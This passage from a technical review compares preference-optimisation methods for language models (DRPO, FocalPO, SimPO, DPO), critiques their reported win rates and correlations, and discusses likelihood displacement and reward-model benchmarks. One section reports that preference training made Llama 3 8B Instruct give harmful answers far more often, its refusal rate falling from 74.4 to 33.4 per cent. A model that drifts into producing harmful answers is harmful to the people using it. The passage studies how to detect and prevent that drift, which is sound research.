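DRPO does not sort by average log-likelihood alone. Its full score, which Zhou and colleagues name the Adaptive Rank Policy Score, is

score(y) = log π(y | x)/|y| + τ·q(y) − β·V_q

Here q is the response's place in the labelled order, from 0 for the best response to 7 for the worst in a list of eight. The term τ·q raises the scores of worse responses relative to better ones. V_q is a running average of the length-normalised log-likelihoods of past responses at the same place. β is 1 by default and has a different role from DPO's β.

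For a better response i to come out ahead of a worse response j, the lead in average log-likelihood must therefore exceed

τ(q_j − q_i) + β(V_i − V_j)

The first part works like SimPO's γ, except that it grows with the distance between the two ranks, so the required gap is small between adjacent responses and large between the best and the worst.

The second part changes during training. Once the policy's average log-likelihood per token is typically 0.4 nats higher for the best responses than for the worst, that gap is added to the lead required in each new list. If τ is 0.01, for example, first place must lead eighth by 0.07 + 0.4, or 0.47. A list with a lead of 0.4 is in the right order by likelihood, but DRPO's score ranks the eighth-place response above the first, so training continues to widen the gap.

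The required lead can also be negative. Early in training, the running averages might be −1.3 for the best responses and −1.1 for the worst. The required lead is then 0.07 − 0.2, or −0.13, so a best response at −1.25 outranks a worst response at −1.15 even though it is less likely. The running averages bring back a mild form of the problem with DPO's score. DRPO needs no reference model, but it measures each response against a baseline for its rank, so a perfect diffNDCG does not guarantee that the likelihoods are in the right order.

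### DRPO's results

Zhou and colleagues later retitled their paper *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment*, but the figures here are from the 2024 version. Each of their lists combines the two responses to a prompt in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) data with six written by a fine-tuned Qwen1.5-4B model. A small reward model compared all eight, and each response's label is its average probability of winning, as in LiPO.

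They then trained Qwen1.5-0.5B for one pass through the data. GPT-4 compared its answers with the dataset's preferred responses, with instructions to choose the more helpful, harmless and concise one. The last two columns use the reward model that labelled the training data. All win rates are in per cent.

| Method | GPT-4, against preferred response | Reward model, against preferred response | Reward model, against starting model |
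|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 28.26 (±3.40) | 34.96 | 59.18 |
| DPO, all pairs | 33.90 (±1.04) | 45.70 | 69.72 |
| LiPO | 35.59 (±4.28) | 53.71 | 79.10 |
| NeuralSort | 26.40 (±4.30) | 35.35 | 60.55 |
| DRPO | 42.80 (±5.01) | 58.40 | 79.88 |

DRPO has the highest win rate in every column. With GPT-4 as the judge, it leads LiPO by 7.2 points, but the ranges overlap, and the two methods' win rates against the starting model are almost equal. The evidence is stronger for the 1.8-billion-parameter version, where DRPO's win rate with GPT-4 as the judge was 69.08 per cent (±3.33) and LiPO's was 62.95 per cent (±2.58).

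An ablation on the smaller model is more useful because it separates the two changes. It tests diffNDCG against a cross-entropy loss, which compares the soft order with the correct one and penalises every misplacement equally, whether at the top or the bottom of the ranking. The figures are GPT-4 win rates.

| Loss on the sorting network | Implicit reward | DRPO's score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 28.97 (±1.46) | 33.06 (±5.33) |
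| diffNDCG | 38.30 (±3.35) | 42.80 (±5.01) |

Changing the loss adds 9 to 10 points to the win rate with either score, and changing the score adds 4 to 4.5 points with either loss. On these figures, the loss matters about twice as much as the score, but the ablation doesn't directly measure ranking accuracy. Zhou and colleagues track ranking accuracy only during DRPO's training, where it rises along with NDCG and win rate.

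Cross-entropy is also a poor substitute for the Bradley-Terry loss. With the implicit reward, it scored 28.97, while DPO on all pairs scored 33.90. diffNDCG improves on that DPO result by 4.4 points, about as much as the new score adds. This comparison is also the closest in the paper to PPA against DPO.

Zhou and colleagues tested the remaining combination by using their score in DPO with two responses per prompt. The GPT-4 win rate rose from 28.68 to 31.80 per cent on the smaller model and from 49.26 to 50.43 per cent on the larger. These gains are modest, and the score resembles SimPO's only loosely because it adds running averages.

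NDCG's particular discount seems to contribute little. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the logarithm with 1/position, the win rate was 43.37 per cent. The two other discounts they tried gave 40.53 and 40.37 per cent, and all three results are well within the spread of the original. They also report that the list methods beat DPO even when each prompt has only two responses, and take this as a sign that listwise training is better. But a list of two contains only one pair, so the advantage there must come from the shape of the loss, the size of the labels or the score.

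### Why NeuralSort did badly here and well in PPA

PPA, which is based on NeuralSort, narrowly led Zhao and colleagues' comparisons. In the DRPO experiments, however, NeuralSort did worse than DPO trained on one pair when GPT-4 was the judge. NeuralSort also trailed DPO trained on all pairs by 9 points against the starting model, the opponent Zhao and colleagues mostly used, so the choice of opponent does not explain why the two studies' results differ.

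The loss is one likely reason. The 28.97 per cent win rate listed for the plain sorting network baseline is the ablation's cross-entropy result. If Zhou and colleagues trained the NeuralSort baseline in the same way, it never optimised NDCG, and its 26.40 per cent should be compared with 28.97 per cent. The spreads of those two results overlap.

Zhou and colleagues attribute NeuralSort's weakness to a matrix that overestimates some gains. Sinkhorn scaling corrects this defect, and PPA did much worse without it. Because PPA includes the scaling, their criticism of unscaled NeuralSort does not apply to it.

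Neither reason fully explains the results of PiRank, a web-search method that also smooths NDCG with NeuralSort. On the smaller model, PiRank won 26.08 per cent of comparisons with the implicit reward and 42.35 per cent with DRPO's score, almost the same as DRPO itself. On the larger model, the same change raised its win rate from 50.71 to 66.56 per cent. So a NeuralSort-based NDCG can work well on this data, and the sorting network is not essential to DRPO's success.

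The 16-point jump is far larger than the effect of changing the score in any other method. Fast Soft Sort, another differentiable sort, gained 3 points on the smaller model and 4 on the larger. A soft sort responds to score differences relative to its temperature, so PiRank's settings may have suited the range of the new score better than that of the implicit reward. Zhao and colleagues tested several values of PPA's temperature and β before choosing them, whereas Zhou and colleagues kept β at 0.1 for DPO and LiPO throughout the HH experiments. The two papers also used different starting models and data. The setups differ enough to explain the conflicting results, but only a run of PPA on the HH lists would show which difference matters most.

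### SimPO and DRPO on the same benchmark

Zhou and colleagues leave SimPO out of their comparisons. But they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, and their figures for the starting model and DPO in that setup are identical to those Meng and colleagues published for the base version of Mistral, so we can roughly compare the two right-hand cells on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Win rate corrected for length | Raw win rate |
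|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 20.8 |
| LiPO | 25.3 | 18.9 |
| DRPO | 26.5 | 19.6 |

DRPO leads SimPO by 5 points with the length correction and trails by 1.2 points without it. DRPO also had four graded responses per prompt, compared with SimPO's one pair, and Zhou and colleagues used memory-saving training that updates only a small set of added weights. LiPO, which keeps the implicit reward, comes within 1.2 points of DRPO on both measures. The extra responses and their labels may affect win rates on this benchmark more than the choice between the two scores does.

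*GapPO* (2026) weights each pair by the difference between its two annotation scores, so a pair scored 4.8 and 1.2 counts 12 times as much as one scored 3.2 and 2.9. This is close to what LambdaRank would do with two responses per prompt. On UltraFeedback pairs, *GapPO* reports consistently better results than SimPO with three models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

It evaluates models by pairwise accuracy and by the rank correlation between their rewards and the annotation scores. SimPO's reward is the average likelihood, so its pairwise accuracy is the length-normalised ranking accuracy. The improvement suggests that the size of the label differences helps a model order responses even when each prompt has only one pair.

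## FocalPO and win rates: whether correcting more rankings gives a better model

A chatbot user reads one newly written answer and never sees how the model would rank a set of stored ones, so correcting a ranking is useful mainly if it also leads to better answers. *FocalPO* starts from the finding that DPO seldom corrects wrong rankings, and concludes that training should give less weight to the pairs the model ranks wrongly.

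### Less weight on the wrong pairs

Focal loss, which comes from computer vision, gives difficult examples more weight. FocalPO turns the idea around. If p is σ(margin), the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded choice under DPO, the loss for a pair is

L = −p^γ · log p

The FocalPO loss equals the DPO loss when γ = 0. The researchers used γ = 0.05. They had first tried the factor (1 − p)^(−γ), but it often produced invalid gradients.

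Without the factor β, the gradient weight of a pair is 1 − p under DPO and (1 − p) · p^γ · (1 + γ log p) under FocalPO. The table gives both weights for several margins. The last column is for the loss −(1 − p) · log p, which the researchers used to test the opposite emphasis.

| Margin | DPO | FocalPO | Opposite emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.580 | 1.020 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.708 | 0.999 |
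| 0 | 0.500 | 0.466 | 0.423 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.028 |

FocalPO never gives a pair more weight than DPO does. It reduces the weight of wrongly ordered pairs more than that of correctly ordered ones, so the correctly ordered pairs gain weight only relative to the others. The researchers describe the weights as a bell curve that peaks near a margin of zero, but with γ = 0.05 the formula's peak is at about −2.2, so moderately wrong pairs still get the most weight. The weight becomes negative below a margin of −20, where training would push the pair further in the wrong direction.

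In practice the change is even smaller. For Mistral 7B the researchers set β to 0.01, so a pair whose log-likelihood gap has moved 50 nats the wrong way has a margin of only −0.5. FocalPO gives that pair 91 per cent of its DPO weight, compared with 95 per cent for a pair whose gap has moved 50 nats the right way.

### Ranked correctly by which score?

FocalPO counts a pair as correctly ranked if the preferred response has the higher implicit reward. Citing Chen and colleagues, FocalPO states that DPO often fails to correct mistakes in the implicit reward's rankings from before training. But every implicit reward is zero before training, so there are no such mistakes. The rankings that DPO seldom corrected in Chen and colleagues' work were based on likelihood.

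A pair's margin and its likelihood gap can call for opposite treatment. Suppose β is 0.1 and training moves one pair's likelihood gap from −20 to −10 and another's from +20 to +10. The first pair has a margin of 1, so FocalPO treats it as correct and keeps 97 per cent of its DPO weight, although the policy still prefers the worse response. The second has a margin of −1 and keeps only 87 per cent, although the policy ranks it correctly. FocalPO's results therefore can't show whether training should give less weight to pairs that are misranked by likelihood.

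### FocalPO's results

The researchers trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, and the instruct version of Llama 3 8B on pairs of its own responses that ArmoRM had scored. The table gives win rates as percentages.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 48.2 | 47.5 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SimPO | 53.7 | 47.5 | 33.8 |
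| Llama 3 8B, FocalPO | 54.7 | 49.8 | 34.6 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 20.6 | 18.6 | 16.4 |
| Mistral 7B, SimPO | 21.5 | 21.4 | 17.0 |
| Mistral 7B, FocalPO | 22.5 | 20.1 | 17.1 |

FocalPO beats DPO on every measure, by 0.7 to 6.5 points, and SimPO on all but one. Most of these leads are small for benchmarks of 805 and 500 questions. The training setup also has a large effect on scores. Meng and colleagues reported a length-corrected win rate of 15.1 per cent for DPO on a Mistral 7B base model trained on UltraFeedback, 5.5 points below the FocalPO paper's figure for DPO. FocalPO's lead over DPO on Mistral is only 1.9 points. The FocalPO researchers trained the DPO and FocalPO models themselves but used released models for SimPO.

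Results on other tests are mixed. With Llama, FocalPO scored higher than DPO on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods (59.7 against 56.3), but lower on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (72.6 against 75.4).

A loss that emphasises wrongly ranked pairs gave worse results than DPO, and the researchers take this as evidence that training should concentrate on correctly ranked pairs. However, this loss changes DPO's weighting far more than FocalPO does. Under DPO, a pair with a margin of −2 gets 7.4 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 2. FocalPO reduces that ratio to 6.0, while the opposite loss raises it to 36. The test therefore shows that a very strong emphasis on wrongly ranked pairs does harm, though a mild one might not.

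The researchers point out that SimPO also reduces the emphasis on wrongly ranked pairs. With a target margin of 1, the same two pairs would have a weight ratio of 3.5, so by this measure SimPO departs further from DPO than FocalPO does.

### The case for correcting rankings

Chen and colleagues argue that ranking accuracy matters even if users never see the rankings, because language models are used to judge other models' responses and to produce their own training signals. If a model ranks responses badly, its mistakes can carry into the next round of training.

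Making a bad response less likely than a good one should also improve what a deployed model writes, because the model samples from its own likelihoods. But this applies only to the two responses in the pair, out of the enormous number the model could write.

Their examples also give some support to FocalPO's approach. Pairs that are easy to learn generally have less ambiguous labels, so a method that prioritises correcting the hardest pairs may fit more labelling mistakes. They also note that a model could learn to classify preference pairs very well without being able to write good text.

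### Accuracy and win rate during DPO training

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy and answer quality while training Pythia 2.8B with DPO, to see whether the two improve together. At several checkpoints, the model wrote responses to 500 prompts from the training data, and GPT-4 judged them with AlpacaEval's automatic procedure.

Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, as the model's weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on test data was still falling, so this was not ordinary overfitting. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest test loss or the highest ranking accuracy would have passed over an earlier one that wrote better answers.

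A second experiment varied the influence of the reference model. With δ again standing for the policy's likelihood gap and δ_ref for the reference model's, the modified loss is

L = −log σ(β(δ − s·δ_ref))

Here s is a scale that takes nine values from 0 to 2. At s = 1 the loss is the DPO loss, and at s = 0 it no longer depends on the reference model. The table shows the effect of s at β = 0.1 on two pairs, one that the reference model misranks by 20 nats and one that it ranks correctly by 20 nats.

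| Scale s | Starting weight, misranked pair | Starting weight, correctly ranked pair | Loss at which the misranked pair flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.018 |

Training starts by concentrating on pairs the model ranks wrongly by likelihood when s is below 1, and on pairs it already ranks correctly when s is above 1. This experiment therefore comes closer than FocalPO to testing the two strategies on likelihood rankings.

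As in the first experiment, ranking accuracy and win rate moved together when the reference model had a strong influence, but in opposite directions among models that had drifted far from it. Chen and colleagues suggest that increasing the margin too much damages the writing ability a model acquires in pretraining. They recommend monitoring both measures and, when they diverge, adding new preference data from the current model.

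This is good evidence that ranking accuracy is an unreliable guide late in training. It is weaker evidence for where the divergence begins, because the experiments used one small model and one dataset, and a win rate from 500 responses has a standard error of about two points. The distance between two models' weights is also only a rough measure of how much their outputs differ. Still, SimPO's tests of larger target margins showed the same divergence.

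### Three measures that rise together in DRPO

Zhou and colleagues report a more encouraging pattern for DRPO. They saved checkpoints while training Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion parameters and calculated the Pearson correlation between each pair of measures. A correlation of 1 would mean that any increase in one measure comes with a proportional increase in the other.

| Measures | 0.5 billion | 1.8 billion |
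|---|---|---|
| NDCG and win rate | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Ranking accuracy and win rate | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| NDCG and ranking accuracy | 0.99 | 0.98 |

They conclude that optimising NDCG can improve both win rate and ranking accuracy. The correlations cannot support that conclusion, because the checkpoints come from a single run, and almost any two measures that improve steadily with the amount of training will correlate. If eight checkpoints had win rates of 50, 60, 66, 70, 73, 75, 76 and 77 per cent, for example, the correlation between win rate and checkpoint number would be 0.93.

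The samples are also small. Most of the published p-values are consistent with eight checkpoints per model. The exception is the p-value for the correlation between NDCG and win rate on the larger model, which is printed as 0.00084 but would be about 0.0084 with eight checkpoints. A correlation of 0.84 from eight independent points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.34 to 0.97, and successive checkpoints are not independent.

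The figures also give no reason to prefer NDCG to ranking accuracy. The two measures are almost perfectly correlated, and their correlations with win rate differ by only 0.003 on the smaller model and 0.04 on the larger.

Another problem is that the win rates in this analysis come from the reward model that labelled DRPO's training lists. Zhou and colleagues describe NDCG as strongly correlated with human preference win rates, but a policy that learns to favour the answers the reward model scores highly will improve on all three measures, whether or not people like those answers.

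A causal test has to change only the objective. DRPO's ablation did this, and smooth NDCG beat cross-entropy. But PPA's win rates tended to fall as its loss got closer to true NDCG, so a better list metric does not always produce better answers.

### When both responses become less likely

A model can start ranking a pair correctly even as the preferred response becomes less likely. The ranking depends only on the preferred response's log-likelihood minus the dispreferred one's, and this difference also grows if both fall but the dispreferred one falls faster. In this invented example, the model chooses among a few short answers.

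| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 30% | 4% |
| Dispreferred | 60% | 1% |
| All others | 10% | 95% |

The preferred answer was half as likely as the other one and is now four times as likely, so the rank flip succeeded. But the model now gives the preferred answer only 4 per cent of the time, down from 30. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss still falls from 0.69 to 0.59. Reward accuracy on this pair is 100 per cent, and NDCG is 1 whether one sorts the answers by implicit reward or by likelihood.

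Switching from Bradley-Terry to NDCG does not prevent this, because both depend only on the differences between scores. If every response in a list lost the same amount of log-likelihood, neither objective would change. A longer list covers more responses, but still only a tiny share of those a model could write.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred responses become less likely on average while the loss falls. The displacement is benign if the lost probability goes to responses that are just as good, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. Whether it is benign in the example depends on how good the other answers are.

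They produced it in a very simple setting with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens and then trained each with DPO on one prompt at a time. The figures are averages over ten prompts, at the point of the largest drop.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
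|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | a form of "no", but also "Yes" |

The first case is benign, and the other two are partly catastrophic. The preferred tokens started with such high probabilities that they must usually have been more likely than the dispreferred ones before DPO began, and training widened the gap. Ranking accuracy would therefore have stayed near 100 per cent throughout, even as the first and third models almost stopped giving the preferred answer.

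This happens because a model represents each token as a vector, and a DPO step moves the model along the difference between the preferred token's vector and the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, so much of what their vectors have in common cancels in the subtraction, and the remainder can point towards "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity that predicts which pairs cause the most displacement. A language model computes a vector, called a hidden embedding, for the text up to each token. If H_w and H_l are the sums of these vectors over the preferred and dispreferred responses, the score is

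CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other. The theory simplifies the network by treating the hidden embeddings as free parameters, but the score also identified the most harmful pairs in real preference data.

Razin and colleagues used preference training to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly raises the likelihood of preferred responses.

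*Preference learning made easy* (2025) generalises this argument. It says an objective has "win rate-correspondence" if improving the objective always raises the win rate. DPO lacks this property, even though it has the same optimum as an objective that maximises win rate with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. A model that has not reached the optimum can rank the pairs in the dataset better while shifting probability to poor responses outside it. This could explain the falling win rates in the Pythia experiment, although that experiment did not track where the probability went.

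### Which measure predicts better answers?

The most direct test would be to train many policies with different objectives, measure reward accuracy, ranking accuracy and NDCG for each, and check which metric best predicts win rate. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison. The closest evidence comes from studies of reward models, which compare accuracy on stored preference pairs with the quality of the text the reward model helps produce.

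DPO training can improve a model's answers even when the model's implicit reward ranks responses poorly. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, the implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B DPO ordered 55.4 per cent of pairs correctly, against 70.0 per cent for Skywork-Reward-V2, a separate reward model of similar size. When the task was to pick the best of several responses, the figures were 31.1 and 49.2 per cent. But according to *RewardBench 2* (2025), DPO training raised Tulu 3 8B's average score on a set of ordinary tasks from 54.1 to 60.3. The two benchmarks test different things, so these results don't conflict. They show that the quality of a model's answers can't be inferred from its reward accuracy on unfamiliar pairs.

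The value of accuracy also depends on how developers use the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, the reward model picks one of N responses, so only the order matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. One reason is that reinforcement learning also uses the size of the rewards. Scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 put three responses in the right order but are so close together that they hardly change the policy.

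Experiments with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, are consistent with this. *RewardBench 2* found that its accuracy benchmark could identify bad reward models but not rank good ones. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Policies performed significantly worse when their base model or training prompts differed from the reward model's, whatever the reward model's benchmark score.

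In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) use NDCG to measure how well a benchmark predicts results. Their benchmark has 2,830 pairs of good answers, and in each pair only one answer meets a particular user's wishes. They ranked six reward models by accuracy on these pairs, and again by the quality of the answers Qwen2.5 0.5B produced when each reward model was used for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO. A larger Qwen model graded these answers against the user's wishes.

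| Agreement between the two rankings | Best of 16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG | 0.918 | 0.927 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.257 | 0.371 |

The benchmark looks like an excellent predictor under NDCG but a weak one under Spearman's correlation, which treats all positions alike. With six models, about a third of random orders would reach a correlation of 0.257 or more, and a quarter would reach 0.371. Ma and colleagues call the accuracy score a faithful predictor and defend the rankings on the grounds that each accuracy is based on about a thousand pairs, but there are still only six models to compare.

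An NDCG above 0.9 is also less impressive than it sounds. If the six models are graded from 5 to 0 and NDCG is calculated with the usual gain, a random order averages 0.69. An order with the best model first and the other five reversed scores 0.89, even though its Spearman correlation is −0.14. Such an order may be acceptable to a developer who only wants to choose the best reward model. The new benchmark did better on both measures than two older ones, whose NDCG was between 0.66 and 0.70.

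Even a strong general reward model may choose badly when users differ. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) used four such models, including ArmoRM, to pick from up to 64 candidates on nine personalised writing tasks, and measured quality by ROUGE-L, which counts the overlap in wording with a reference text. On the three tasks that called for long answers, choosing from more candidates never improved on taking a single one. The reward models helped most with product recommendations, where the best of them achieved at most 23 per cent of the possible improvement. Because overlap in wording is a crude measure of quality, the result is better treated as a reason for caution when transferring reward models between tasks than as a judgement of the models' overall quality.

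Some comparisons also use a different score for each model. *AgenticGen* (2026), which describes a system for making video advertisements, reports that DPO raised preference accuracy from 50.2 to 57.4 per cent. The first figure comes from ranking responses by the starting model's likelihood, and the second from ranking them by the implicit reward after DPO. Under implicit reward, every pair would have been a tie for the starting model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half correct, which would give the starting model exactly 50 per cent, so the reported gain is about right as a gain in reward accuracy. Checking whether DPO improved the likelihood ranking would also require the trained model's accuracy by likelihood.
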